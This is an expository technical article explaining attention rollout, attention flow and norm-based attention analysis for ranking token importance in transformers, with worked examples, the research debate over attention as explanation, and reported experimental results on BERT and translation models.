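# Attention rollout and norm-based attention analysis: how they rank tokens and where they mislead

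## What does a transformer layer do to a token, and what makes a token important?

Attention rollout and norm-based attention analysis score how much each token, or part of the input text, matters inside a transformer, the type of neural network behind almost all current language models. Both methods use quantities that the network already computes as it processes the text. Attention rollout multiplies matrices of attention weights across layers, while norm-based analysis measures the length of the vectors that tokens add to one another. Researchers use the scores to rank tokens, for example to find the words in a film review that led a classifier to label it negative. How much to trust such a ranking depends on what a layer does to a token and on what "important" means.

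A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector of $d$ numbers for each one (its embedding). A stack of layers then rewrites these vectors, and the model uses the last layer's vectors to predict a missing word, the next word or a label. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation. Much of the research on token rankings uses BERT, a model Google released in 2018 that reads a whole text at once, in both directions. Its smaller version, BERT-base, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, and $d = 768$. Every BERT input starts with a classification token, and a separator token closes each segment of text.

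### One token through one layer

Let $x_1, \dots, x_n$ be the row vectors that enter a layer, one for each position in the text. An attention head multiplies each of them by three learned matrices and adds learned biases, which gives a query, a key and a value vector:

$$q_i = x_i W_Q + b_Q, \qquad k_i = x_i W_K + b_K, \qquad v_i = x_i W_V + b_V$$

With $H$ heads in a layer, each of these vectors has $d' = d/H$ numbers (64 in BERT-base). Queries and keys only set the weights, and the value vectors are what the head averages. To get the weights for position $i$, the head takes the dot product of its query with the key at every position $j$, divides by $\sqrt{d'}$, and applies the softmax function, which exponentiates the scores and rescales them to sum to 1:

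$$\alpha_{i,j} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d'})}{\sum_{m=1}^{n} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d'})}$$

This $\alpha_{i,j}$ is the attention weight, the share between 0 and 1 that position $i$ gives to position $j$. The weights of one head form an $n \times n$ matrix $A$, with a row for each receiving position and a column for each source position. Every row sums to 1, even when nothing in the text is relevant to position $i$. In models that generate text from left to right, such as the GPT family, a mask sets the scores of later positions to minus infinity, so position $i$ can give weight only to itself and earlier positions.

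The head now averages the value vectors with these weights, and a further learned matrix, the output projection $W_O$, maps the average back to $d$ numbers. Vaswani and colleagues wrote this step as one large matrix applied to all heads side by side. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, cut that matrix into one block per head and moved it inside the sum, which changes nothing in the result because the operations are linear. With a superscript $h$ for the head, the output of the attention block at position $i$ is

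$$y_i = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \alpha_{i,j}^{h}\, f^{h}(x_j), \qquad f^{h}(x) = (x W_V^{h} + b_V^{h})\, W_O^{h}$$

Token $j$ adds its transformed vector $f^h(x_j)$, multiplied by the attention weight, to position $i$. Ranking tokens by attention weight alone ignores the transformed vector, and norm-based analysis is meant to correct this omission.

Next comes the residual connection, which adds the block's input to its output, so that position $i$ carries its earlier vector forward whatever attention brings in. Layer normalization then subtracts from the sum the mean $\mu$ of its own entries, divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$, and rescales and shifts each entry with learned vectors $\gamma$ and $\beta$:

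$$z_i = \mathrm{LN}(x_i + y_i), \qquad \mathrm{LN}(u) = \frac{u - \mu(u)}{\sigma(u)} \odot \gamma + \beta$$

Last in the layer is the feed-forward network, two matrix multiplications with a simple non-linear function between them. It has its own residual connection and its own normalization, and its result is the vector that enters the next layer:

$$\tilde{x}_i = \mathrm{LN}(z_i + \mathrm{FFN}(z_i)), \qquad \mathrm{FFN}(z) = \max(0,\, z W_1 + b_1)\, W_2 + b_2$$

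The feed-forward network processes each position separately, so mixing, the entry of information from other positions into a token's representation, happens only in the attention block. The rest of the layer can still make an attention-based ranking misleading, because the feed-forward network holds most of an encoder's parameters and can amplify or suppress what attention has just brought in. When the layer matters, $x_i^l$ denotes the vector at position $i$ after layer $l$, and $x_i^0$ denotes the embedding.

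BERT follows this order of steps, but most later models do not. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) notes that modern transformers normalize the input of each block instead of its output, and that models such as Llama 2 don't subtract the mean. Nothing then rescales the running sum between layers, so the final vector is the embedding plus everything the attention and feed-forward blocks have added. This difference alone may prevent a finding about how BERT balances the old vector against the new material from carrying over to later models.

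### Why position j stops standing for token j

In the first layer, $x_j$ is the embedding of token $j$ and contains nothing from other tokens, so the attention weights compare input tokens. From the second layer on, each $x_j$ already mixes information from several tokens, and every layer mixes it further. If position 5 drew heavily on position 2 in the first layer, a large weight on position 5 in the second layer is partly a weight on token 2, but the attention map shows it only under position 5.

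Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, measured how far this goes in BERT-base. They took the gradient of every hidden vector with respect to every input embedding (how much the hidden vector changes when that embedding changes slightly), and expressed each token's gradient length as a share of the total. The token at the vector's own position had a median share of 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. In the first three layers, a position's own token was always the largest contributor. By the last two layers, it was not the largest for 30% of tokens. Gradient shares measure only sensitivity to small changes, and contribution can be defined in other ways, but another definition would have to give a figure far above 10.7% to restore the simple reading of the map.

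The same experiments also showed that the input token can usually be identified from its hidden vector. Brunner and colleagues trained a linear map from hidden vectors back to embeddings, then looked for the nearest embedding in the same input. This recovered the right token for 93% of positions in the last layer. The candidates were only the tokens of that input, 58 on average, which made the task easier than searching BERT's whole vocabulary. The way hidden vectors encode the token also changes with depth, since a map trained on the first layer recovered fewer than 70% of tokens when they applied it to layers 11 and 12.

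A token can often be recovered from its vector even after heavy mixing, because telling it from 57 others requires only a small distinctive component. A tenth of the total can be enough. A row of a high-layer attention map can therefore be labeled with the word at that position, if the label means "the vector that began as this word". However, a weight of 0.4 in that word's column does not imply that the word accounts for 40% of any quantity.

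### Three meanings of "important"

A token's importance can mean how much it contributed to some vector, how sensitive the output is to small changes in the token, or what would happen if the token were removed. These three measures can give different answers even for a weighted sum of two tokens.

Suppose a head gives weight 0.8 to token A and 0.2 to token B, and the transformed vectors are single numbers equal to the inputs, 1 for A and 10 for B. The weighted sum is $0.8 \cdot 1 + 0.2 \cdot 10 = 2.8$.

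| Measure | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution to the sum | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| Sensitivity of the sum (weights held fixed) | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Change in the sum when the token's value becomes zero | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| Change in the sum when the token disappears and the other takes all the weight | 7.2 | 1.8 |

B contributes more, but a small change in A changes the sum four times as much as the same change in B. Removing tokens can rank either one first, depending on the method. Setting a token's value to zero subtracts exactly its contribution, so B ranks first. Deleting the token from the text makes the softmax redistribute its weight to the remaining tokens, so A ranks first, and the sum jumps from 2.8 to 10 without it. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) objects to measuring mixing by deletion because changing the input alters the queries and keys, so the measurement compares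 two different attention patterns.

Now suppose both tokens hold the number 2. Their contributions are 1.6 and 0.4, but deleting either token leaves the sum at 2. Each token makes the other redundant, so a removal test scores both at zero. Such redundancy is common in real texts. For example, a review that calls a film dull in three places still calls it dull after any one of them is removed.

Which of these meanings is appropriate depends on the question. Someone studying how a layer builds its vectors needs to know how much each token contributes, while someone asking whether a loan decision would have been different without a certain word needs to know the effect of removing that word. A method can mislead when it measures one kind of importance and its users interpret the result as another.

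### The yardsticks

Researchers judge a ranking by comparing it with scores that depend on the model's output. The blank-out score replaces one token at a time with an unknown or neutral token and records how far the probability of the correct answer falls. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020), which introduced attention rollout, used this score as its main test. Because the score measures the effect of removing a token, it can miss tokens whose information is repeated elsewhere in the input.

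Gradient scores measure how sensitive an output $g$, such as the probability of a label, is to small changes in a token's embedding. The score for token $i$ is the length of $\nabla_{x_i} g$. Gradient times input is the dot product $\nabla_{x_i} g \cdot x_i$, which also depends on the embedding's size. In the sum above, it gives $0.8 \cdot 1 = 0.8$ for A and $0.2 \cdot 10 = 2$ for B. These are exactly the tokens' contributions, because the sum is linear once the weights are fixed. A whole transformer is not linear, so the product only approximates each token's contribution. When the output has levelled off near certainty, the gradient can be close to zero even for a token whose removal would change the output considerably.

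Spearman rank correlation says how well two rankings of the same $n$ tokens agree. With $\delta_i$ for the difference between the two ranks of token $i$, and no ties,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i \delta_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

It ranges from 1 for identical order, through 0 for no relation, to −1 for reversed order. It gives the order of tokens at the bottom of the list as much weight as the order at the top, which is a drawback when a user looks only at the top five.

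Abnar and Zuidema used these tools to test whether high-layer attention ranks input tokens by importance. They trained a small 6-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural, and it reached an accuracy of 0.96. Over 2,000 test sentences, they correlated the classification token's attention weights with blank-out scores. The mean correlation was 0.69 in the first layer and between −0.11 and 0.29 in layers two to six, with a very wide spread between sentences. This is one small model on one grammatical task, but the correlation drops after the first layer, as we would expect from the mixing argument.

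Two further measures test groups of tokens. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, assembled seven datasets in which people had marked the passages that support each answer. If $p_c(x)$ is the model's probability for its predicted class $c$ on the text $x$, and $r$ is the set of top-ranked tokens, then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p_c(x) - p_c(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p_c(x) - p_c(r)$$

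Comprehensiveness is how much the model's confidence drops without the top-ranked tokens, so a higher value is better. Sufficiency is how much it drops with only those tokens, so a lower value is better. DeYoung and colleagues average each measure over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of tokens so that the result doesn't depend on one cut-off.

Both measure faithfulness, the degree to which importance scores reflect what the model's output depends on. A ranking can also be merely plausible, meaning that people find it convincing. For a BERT-based classifier of film reviews, attention weights agreed with the human markings better than LIME scores did (0.417 against 0.280, with random scores at 0.259). LIME fits a simple model to the classifier's answers on altered copies of the text. It scored higher than attention on comprehensiveness (0.187 against 0.129). So a heat map that looks right to a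 reader is weak evidence of what the model relies on.

DeYoung and colleagues call how to measure faithfulness an open question, and the scores can be manipulated. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes a procedure that raised the comprehensiveness of a random ranking from 0.05 to 0.65 on one ERASER dataset without changing the classifier's accuracy score. Comparing rankings on one unaltered model is safer than comparing scores across models.

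### The dispute over attention as explanation

The debate over whether attention weights explain a model's predictions is older than most work on rollout and norms. It began with recurrent networks that read a text word by word and have a single attention layer on top. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should go with a different prediction. They found only weak agreement with gradients and leave-one-out scores, and they could often construct very different weights that left the prediction almost unchanged. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set attention weights to zero in trained text classifiers. Removing the item with the highest weight usually left the decision unchanged, and removing items in order of their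 gradients tended to flip the decision sooner than removing them in order of attention. They concluded that attention only "noisily predicts" importance. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the weights cannot be detached from the network that learned to compute them, and that a second explanation does not make the first one false. They could still train whole models to imitate the original predictions with different attention, but the weights differed less than those Jain and Wallace had constructed. A simple classifier that sees each word in isolation also did worse with the new weights, scoring 0.700 on film reviews compared with 0.905 with the original weights. In their view, whether attention is an explanation depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one.

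The sceptics have the stronger case when attention is used to rank tokens, because ranking tokens by importance to the output is a claim about faithfulness, and Wiegreffe and Pinter concede that alternative weights exist. Plausible weights are not enough for every purpose either. Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, tested human users on tasks where attention correlates well with feature importance, and still concluded that attention maps fail as explanations that raise trust and reliance. But the early experiments also suggest that the attention layer is only part of the problem, and that much of it comes from mixing context into each word. Jain and Wallace found that attention agreed much more closely with gradients in models that process each word separately before the attention layer (a rank correlation of about 0.65 on film reviews, against 0.37 for the recurrent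 model). Serrano and Smith likewise found that attention did about as well as gradients once they removed the part of the network that blends context into each word. This matters for transformers because they mix context into each token again in every layer.

Transformers add a difficulty of their own, because Brunner and colleagues proved that different attention weights can give a head the same output when the text is long enough. If the head's transformed vectors are the rows of a matrix $T$, its output is $AT$. Each row of $T$ is a linear function of a value vector of $d'$ numbers, so $T$ has rank at most $d'$. Once the text has more than $d' + 1$ tokens, a row of $A$ can change without altering its sum of 1 or the output $AT$. Softmax weights are always positive, and they stay positive if the change is small enough. For a BERT-base head and a text of 128 tokens, there are at least 63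 independent directions for such changes. Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply applies here too, because the model computes only one of these sets of weights. Still, some of the attention weight has no effect on the output. Brunner and colleagues proposed subtracting that part and calling the remainder effective attention. Effective and raw attention are identical for texts of fewer than 64 tokens, and their correlation falls as texts grow longer.

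## How does attention rollout score the input tokens?

Attention rollout accounts for mixing by tracing attention back through all the lower layers. Abnar (2020), in *attention flow*, a blog post on the method, gives an example from the small transformer trained to predict verb number. After "The key to the cabinets", the verb's number depends on "key". In the last layer, the classification token spread its attention almost evenly over all positions. But in the third layer it attended mostly to the verb's position, which had attended mostly to "key" in the first layer. These two steps form a chain from the output back to "key", and rollout adds up all such chains.

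### The algorithm

Abnar and Zuidema start from the residual connection. Suppose a layer did nothing except average its input vectors with the attention weights and add the result to its input. A layer with attention matrix $A$ would then turn the stacked vectors $X$ into $X + AX = (I + A)X$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Each row of $I + A$ sums to 2, so they divide by 2. Since a layer has several heads, they first average the heads' matrices:

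$$\bar{A}^{l} = \frac{1}{H} \sum_{h=1}^{H} A^{l,h}, \qquad \tilde{A}^{l} = 0.5\,\bar{A}^{l} + 0.5\,I$$

The rollout matrix is the product of these matrices over all $L$ layers, with the last layer on the left:

$$R = \tilde{A}^{L}\, \tilde{A}^{L-1} \cdots \tilde{A}^{1}$$

Row $i$ of $R$ gives the score of every input token for output position $i$. For a classifier, the relevant row is usually the classification token's, and for a model that fills in a masked word, it is the masked position's. Some models have no single output position because they average all the final vectors. In *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026) studied models of this kind that predict a person's age from metabolic measurements. They average $R$ over the dataset and then sum each column, which ranks the inputs by their average score over all output positions.

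The computation needs one pass through the model and no gradients. PyHealth, a software library for health-care models, implements the same steps. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, write rollout with $I + \bar{A}$ and leave out the division by 2, which makes all scores $2^L$ times larger but doesn't change the ranking.

With the division, each row of $R$ sums to 1, because the rows of every factor do, so the scores can be read as probabilities. *An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout* (Rola, 2026) treats rollout as a Markov chain, a random walk in which each step depends only on the current position. The walk starts at output position $i$ and goes down one layer at a time. In each layer it stays where it is with probability 0.5. Otherwise it draws a position at random according to the attention weights,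 possibly the same one. The score $R_{ij}$ is the probability that the walk ends at input token $j$.

Rollout can also start from a single head. To score tokens for head $k$ in layer $l$, Abnar and Zuidema multiply that head's attention matrix by the rollout of the layers below, where they still average the heads. They don't follow one head through all the layers, because the layers in between combine the heads' outputs. The product can also leave out some layers. *Token-Oriented Semantic Communication with Pretrained Vision Transformers* (2026) describes a version for image classifiers, whose tokens are image patches, that multiplies only a selected range of layers. This version estimated the patches' relevance more accurately than full rollout or last-layer attention.

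### Rollout as a sum over paths

Writing out the matrix product shows what each score contains:

$$R_{ij} = \sum_{k_1, \dots, k_{L-1}} \tilde{A}^{L}_{i\,k_{L-1}}\, \tilde{A}^{L-1}_{k_{L-1}\,k_{L-2}} \cdots \tilde{A}^{1}_{k_1\,j}$$

Each term corresponds to one path from output position $i$ to input token $j$, passing through position $k_l$ after layer $l$. A path's weight is the product of its edge weights, and the token's score is the sum of the weights of all such paths. In a 12-layer model, a 128-token text has $128^{11}$ (about $1.5 \times 10^{23}$) paths between any output position and any input token. Matrix multiplication computes the sum without listing each path.

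If a two-layer model reads three tokens, a, b and c, and c is the output position, only row c of the second layer's attention matrix matters.

| Row | Attention weights on a, b, c | After averaging with the identity |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, a | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 |
| Layer 1, b | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.40, 0.55, 0.05 |
| Layer 1, c | 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.10, 0.10, 0.80 |
| Layer 2, c | 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.05, 0.40, 0.55 |

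Each input token can reach the output by three paths, one through each middle position.

| Input token | Through a | Through b | Through c | Rollout score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.05 · 0.80 = 0.040 | 0.40 · 0.40 = 0.160 | 0.55 · 0.10 = 0.055 | 0.255 |
| b | 0.05 · 0.10 = 0.005 | 0.40 · 0.55 = 0.220 | 0.55 · 0.10 = 0.055 | 0.280 |
| c | 0.05 · 0.10 = 0.005 | 0.40 · 0.05 = 0.020 | 0.55 · 0.80 = 0.440 | 0.465 |

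The second layer's raw attention to b is eight times its attention to a, but their rollout scores are close, at 0.280 for b and 0.255 for a. In the first layer, 0.8 of position b's attention went to a, so part of the second layer's attention to b is indirectly attention to a. This path through b contributes more to a's score than any other path.

Token c comes first with 0.465, although raw attention gives it only 0.1. Nearly all of its score comes from the path that stays at c in both layers. The residual connection alone contributes $0.5 \cdot 0.5 = 0.25$, whatever the attention weights are. In a model with $L$ layers, this guaranteed part is $0.5^L$, or about 0.0002 for 12 layers.

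### Attention flow

Attention flow, a second method from the same paper, uses the same graph of positions and layers with the same edge weights, but treats each weight as a capacity, the maximum flow that edge can carry. At every position between the output position and an input token, the flow in must equal the flow out. The token's score is the largest total flow that can go from the output position to the token within these limits.

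A single path can carry only as much as its narrowest edge, so its weight is the minimum of the edge weights where rollout takes their product. Two edges of 0.4 in a row give 0.4 under flow and 0.16 under rollout. When paths share an edge, they also share its capacity, so their flows can't simply be summed, and the method needs a maximum-flow algorithm. In the three-token example, no two paths to the same input token share an edge, so the scores are easy to compute by hand:

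$$\begin{aligned}
\text{a:}\quad & \min(0.05, 0.80) + \min(0.40, 0.40) + \min(0.55, 0.10) = 0.55 \\
\text{b:}\quad & \min(0.05, 0.10) + \min(0.40, 0.55) + \min(0.55, 0.10) = 0.55 \\
\text{c:}\quad & \min(0.05, 0.10) + \min(0.40, 0.05) + \min(0.55, 0.80) = 0.65
\end{aligned}$$

Now a and b tie, and c is only slightly ahead. The scores sum to 1.75 because the algorithm computes each token's flow separately, with the network's full capacity available each time. Each score is therefore an upper limit on how much could reach the output from that token if the network carried nothing else. Abnar and Zuidema found the same pattern in real models, where flow spread importance over a group of tokens while rollout concentrated it on fewer.

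Flow takes far more computation than rollout. For a text of $n$ tokens, Abnar and Zuidema estimate that rollout takes on the order of $L n^2$ steps and flow on the order of $L^2 n^4$. (The rollout estimate holds for a single output position; multiplying the full matrices in the ordinary way takes on the order of $L n^3$ steps.) By these estimates, doubling the length of the text multiplies the number of steps by 4 for rollout and by 16 for flow. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025), in *Generalized Attention Flow*, timed the methods on a ten-word sentence. Raw attention took 0.123 seconds, rollout 0.154 and their version of attention flow 2.301. Newer flow algorithms run in time almost proportional to the number of edges, but a text of 1,000 tokens in a 12-layer model already gives 12 million edges. Metzger, Siber and colleagues (2022), in *Attention Flows for General Transformers*, suggest shrinking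 the network by skipping or merging layers, or by grouping tokens such as the pieces of one word. Chefer and colleagues left flow out of their experiments because it was too slow.

A theoretical argument also favors flow. *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2021) argues that the flow scores of tokens in the same layer are Shapley values and that rollout scores cannot be. The Shapley value, a concept from game theory, divides a group's payoff by giving each member the average of what it adds over all the orders in which the members could join. The payoff here is the total flow, and the proof assumes that blocking one token leaves the flow through the others unchanged.

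Metzger and colleagues showed that this assumption can fail. If two tokens each have an edge of capacity 0.5 to the same position, and the only edge onward also has capacity 0.5, the first token to join a group adds 0.5 to the group's flow and the second adds nothing. They repaired the result by computing a separate maximum flow for each token and defining a group's payoff as the sum of its members' flows, but they call the repaired result trivial. The same definition would turn any list of scores into Shapley values, including rollout's, so the Shapley property is no reason to choose flow over rollout.

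Azarkhalili and Libbrecht also found that when a single flow has to serve all tokens at once, several different flows can reach the same maximum but give the tokens different scores. Their method adds a penalty term so that only one flow is optimal. Abnar and Zuidema's scores don't have this problem, because each score is the size of a separate maximum flow, and that size has only one possible value.

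### The 2020 experiments

Abnar and Zuidema ran their main test on the same verb-number model, which has 8 heads per layer and vectors of 128 numbers. They chose the task because the subject of the missing verb is clearly the word that should matter. They compared rollout and flow with blank-out scores on the same 2,000 sentences they had used for raw attention, and the table gives the mean Spearman correlations. The rollout and flow scores for a layer trace attention from that layer down to the input.

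| Method | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

In the final layer, rollout scores 0.71 and flow 0.70, much better than raw attention at 0.29. Both methods are also more consistent from sentence to sentence, with a standard deviation of 0.24 for rollout compared with 0.39 for raw attention. However, raw attention in the first layer reaches 0.69, so in this model it ranks the tokens almost as well as rollout over all six layers, provided one knows which layer to pick.

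In the first column, for layer 1, the correlation falls from 0.69 for raw attention to 0.32 for rollout, although the two differ only by the identity matrix. Averaging with the identity halves all the weights in the classification token's row, which keeps the other tokens in the same order. It then adds 0.5 to the classification token's own weight, which puts that token first. The entire drop must therefore come from the rank of this one token, which doesn't represent any word in the sentence. One token can have such a large effect in a short text. If one token in a perfect ranking of 15 moves from last place to first, the correlation falls from 1 to 0.63. The classification token may have affected the figures for the higher layers too, so it makes sense to leave it out when comparing rollout with other rankings of words.

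The advantage over raw attention was smaller in the comparison with input gradients, which used the same model and sentences. In the final layer, the correlation was 0.46 for raw attention, 0.54 for rollout and 0.61 for flow. Abnar and Zuidema concluded that flow is more reliable than rollout. Their evidence comes from the gradients and the middle layers, since the two methods correlate almost equally with blank-out scores in the last two layers.

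The results hardly carried over to a pretrained language model. Abnar and Zuidema tested DistilBERT, a smaller, six-layer version of BERT, fine-tuned on SST-2, a set of film review sentences labeled positive or negative. For 100 sentences, they correlated the final-layer scores with input gradients. The mean correlations were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow, with a standard deviation of about 0.2. Rollout and flow did slightly better, but all three correlations were weak. They report no blank-out scores for this model, so we don't know whether the rankings would have matched the effect of removing tokens more closely. One possible reason for the gap is that verb number usually depends on one word, while several words can contribute to a review's sentiment. The models also differ in size and training, so the experiment doesn't establish the cause.

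In one sentence that the verb-number model got wrong, rollout and flow both gave high scores to a plural noun that was not the subject. Changing that noun to singular flipped the model's answer, which showed that the noun had contributed to the error. Abnar and Zuidema also asked a 24-layer BERT to fill in a missing pronoun. In "The author talked to Sara about [his/her] book", the model gave "his" a higher probability than "her", and both methods scored "author" above "Sara". In "Mary convinced John of [his/her] love", the model gave "her" the higher probability, but rollout scored "John" above "Mary", while flow did the reverse. Abnar suggests that rollout exaggerates differences between tokens because it multiplies weights, and that this can turn small approximation errors into a wrong ranking. However, two sentences are not much evidence, and the test assumes that the model chooses the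 pronoun by attending to the noun that matches it.

In all these models, each token can attend to tokens both before and after it. Abnar and Zuidema warn that with a causal mask, which hides later tokens, both methods are biased toward the start of the text unless the user corrects for it.

### What rollout assumes

Rollout's sum over paths resembles an exact calculation for a simpler network. *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* (2024) explains that if we ignore feed-forward networks and normalization, a transformer's output can be expanded into a sum of separate terms, starting with the original input and what the first layer adds to it. Leaving out biases as well, one layer of such a network computes

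$$x_i^{l} = x_i^{l-1} + \sum_{h=1}^{H} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \alpha_{i,j}^{h}\, x_j^{l-1}\, W_V^{h} W_O^{h}$$

Expanding this over all layers gives one term for each path and each choice of heads along it. Each term contains the product of the attention weights along the path, which rollout keeps, and the product of the matrices $W_V^h W_O^h$, which rollout drops. The equation reduces to $(I + \bar{A})X$ if every $W_V^h W_O^h$ equals the identity matrix divided by $H$. With more than one head, no head can meet this condition, because each head passes information through a vector of only $d' = d/H$ numbers. So rollout is always an approximation in practice, and its accuracy depends on six assumptions. Attention flow uses the same edge weights and makes the same assumptions.

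1. In every layer, the unchanged token and the attention output count equally. The residual weight of 0.5 comes from adding $I$ to $A$ and rescaling, and not from any measurement of the vectors, although measured mixing ratios can show whether it is realistic. Some architectures clearly depart from it. Rola points out that DINOv2, a family of image models, multiplies the output of each block by learned factors before adding it, so its effective residual weight is not literally 0.5.

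2. Heads are interchangeable. Averaging the heads in each layer and then multiplying gives the same result as averaging over all possible combinations of one head per layer. A combination in which the upper head reads exactly what the lower head wrote counts as much as one in which the two have nothing to do with each other. A head whose output is close to zero also counts as much as any other.

3. All tokens have equally large value vectors, so that the attention weight alone determines how much a token adds. If the transformed vector of b were ten times as long as that of a, rollout would give exactly the same scores.

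4. Layer normalization and the feed-forward network have no effect on the ranking. Rollout carries every share unchanged from one layer to the next, even if the feed-forward network has erased the information that a token contributed or made it much stronger. Biccari and colleagues therefore use rollout only to describe how attention spreads information between tokens, and they don't treat its scores as a faithful explanation of a prediction.

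5. Contributions have no sign. Path weights are never negative, so they can only add up. In the three-token example, a gets 0.160 through b and 0.055 through c. If these two contributions pushed the output in opposite directions, they would partly cancel, but rollout would still count 0.215. Chefer and colleagues warn that tokens can get high scores in this way when their contributions should have cancelled out.

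6. The scores don't depend on a target class. Rollout stops at the final vector of the output position and ignores the classifier that turns it into a label, so the scores are the same for "positive" and "negative". PyHealth's function accepts a target class, for compatibility with other methods, and ignores it. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026), which applies rollout to an image classifier, handles this by testing the scores only against the probability of the class that the model predicts. This can show whether the highlighted parts of an image matter for the prediction, but the scores still can't explain why the model chose that class over another.

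## How do norm-based methods measure what one token adds to another?

Attention rollout scores tokens as if all their transformed vectors had the same length. Norm-based analysis measures the vectors' actual lengths, one attention block at a time. Kobayashi and colleagues introduced it in 2020 and tested it on BERT and a translation model. More recently, engineers have used similar scores to choose which tokens a language model can drop from its memory.

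### From a weight to a length

Because the output projection is linear, a head's output is exactly the sum of its weighted transformed vectors, $y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{i,j}\, f(x_j)$. The sum contains one vector per token, so the length of that vector is a natural measure of how much the token adds. Attention weights are never negative, which means the length is just the weight times the length of the transformed vector:

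$$\|\alpha_{i,j}\, f(x_j)\| = \alpha_{i,j}\, \|f(x_j)\|$$

Many models also add a fixed bias vector after the output projection. Kobayashi and colleagues leave it out because it doesn't come from any token. The formula also leaves out the residual connection and layer normalization, which later versions of the method include.

A head with three tokens shows how far the two rankings can differ.

| Token | Attention weight | Length of f(x) | Contribution |
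|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| b | 0.2 | 2 | 0.40 |
| c | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 |

Token a has by far the largest weight but the smallest contribution. Even if all three vectors pointed the same way, a would contribute only 0.07 of a total length of 0.57, or about 12%.

A layer has several heads, and the block adds up their outputs. To score a token for the whole block, Kobayashi and colleagues therefore add the token's vectors over the heads first and take the length afterwards:

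$$\Big\| \sum_{h=1}^{H} \alpha_{i,j}^{h}\, f^{h}(x_j) \Big\|$$

The order of summing vectors and taking lengths matters because heads can cancel each other. Suppose one head adds the vector (1, 0) for token a and another adds (−1, 0). The block then gets nothing from a, but adding the two lengths would give a score of 2. If both heads add (0.5, 0) for token b, its score is 1 either way. Adding lengths would therefore rank a above b, although only b changes the output. The length of a single head's vector is still the right measure for studying that head alone.

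### Large weights on short vectors

Kobayashi and colleagues ran BERT-base on 992 sequences from Wikipedia, each containing two consecutive paragraphs and at most 128 tokens. Within a head, the length of $f(x)$ had an average coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of 0.22, so a typical vector was between 0.78 and 1.22 times as long as the average. In the head with the widest spread, the longest vector was 13 times as long as the shortest. Most of this spread came from the transformation $f$. The input vectors varied less, with a coefficient of 0.12, probably because layer normalization had just rescaled them.

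In BERT, the length of a token's transformed vector depends on the kind of token. Random variation in length would instead mostly swap the ranks of tokens whose attention weights were already close. The table gives the Spearman correlation between this length and the token's attention weight.

| Token type | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Separator | −0.69 |
| Classification token | −0.34 |
| Commas and periods | −0.25 |
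| All other tokens | −0.06 |

For the separator, large weights go with short vectors, and the two largely cancel. Separators, classification tokens and punctuation receive much of the attention in BERT but contribute little to the output. This supports an earlier hypothesis that a head attends to the separator when the text contains nothing relevant to the head. Its weights have to sum to 1, and putting them on a short vector adds almost nothing to the output. The main text describes the table's figures as correlations with the length of $f(x)$, but an appendix defines them with the length of $\alpha f(x)$. Under the appendix's definition, separators that receive more attention would contribute less in absolute terms, which is a stronger claim.

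The length also depends on how common a word is. Kobayashi and colleagues ranked words by their frequency in BERT's training data, with 1 for the most common, and averaged the weights and lengths over all 144 heads. Frequency rank had a correlation of 0.75 with length and 0.06 with weight. Without special tokens, commas and periods, the figures were 0.69 and 0.28. So rarer words tend to have longer vectors, and a norm-based ranking tends to place them higher than an attention ranking does. Kobayashi and colleagues think BERT reduces the contribution of very common words because they carry little information. That is plausible, but the correlation alone doesn't show that the extra length of rare words affects the model's predictions.

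### Matching German words to English ones

In the second experiment, Kobayashi and colleagues compared both scores with human judgments. They trained a transformer to translate from German to English. The part that writes the English attends to the German words at every step, so one can take the German word with the highest score as the match for each English word. They compared these matches with word alignments made by people, using the alignment error rate (lower is better).

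At each step, the model has just read one English word and is about to write the next. When it has read "a" and is about to write "student", the highest score could reasonably fall on the German word for either. The input setting assigns the score to the word the model has just read, and the output setting assigns it to the word the model is about to write. Each number below is the mean of five training runs.

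| Score | Input setting, best layer | Input setting, average layer | Output setting, best layer | Output setting, average layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 29.8 | 68.5 | 47.7 | 68.4 |
| Norm | 25.0 | 60.4 | 41.4 | 62.9 |

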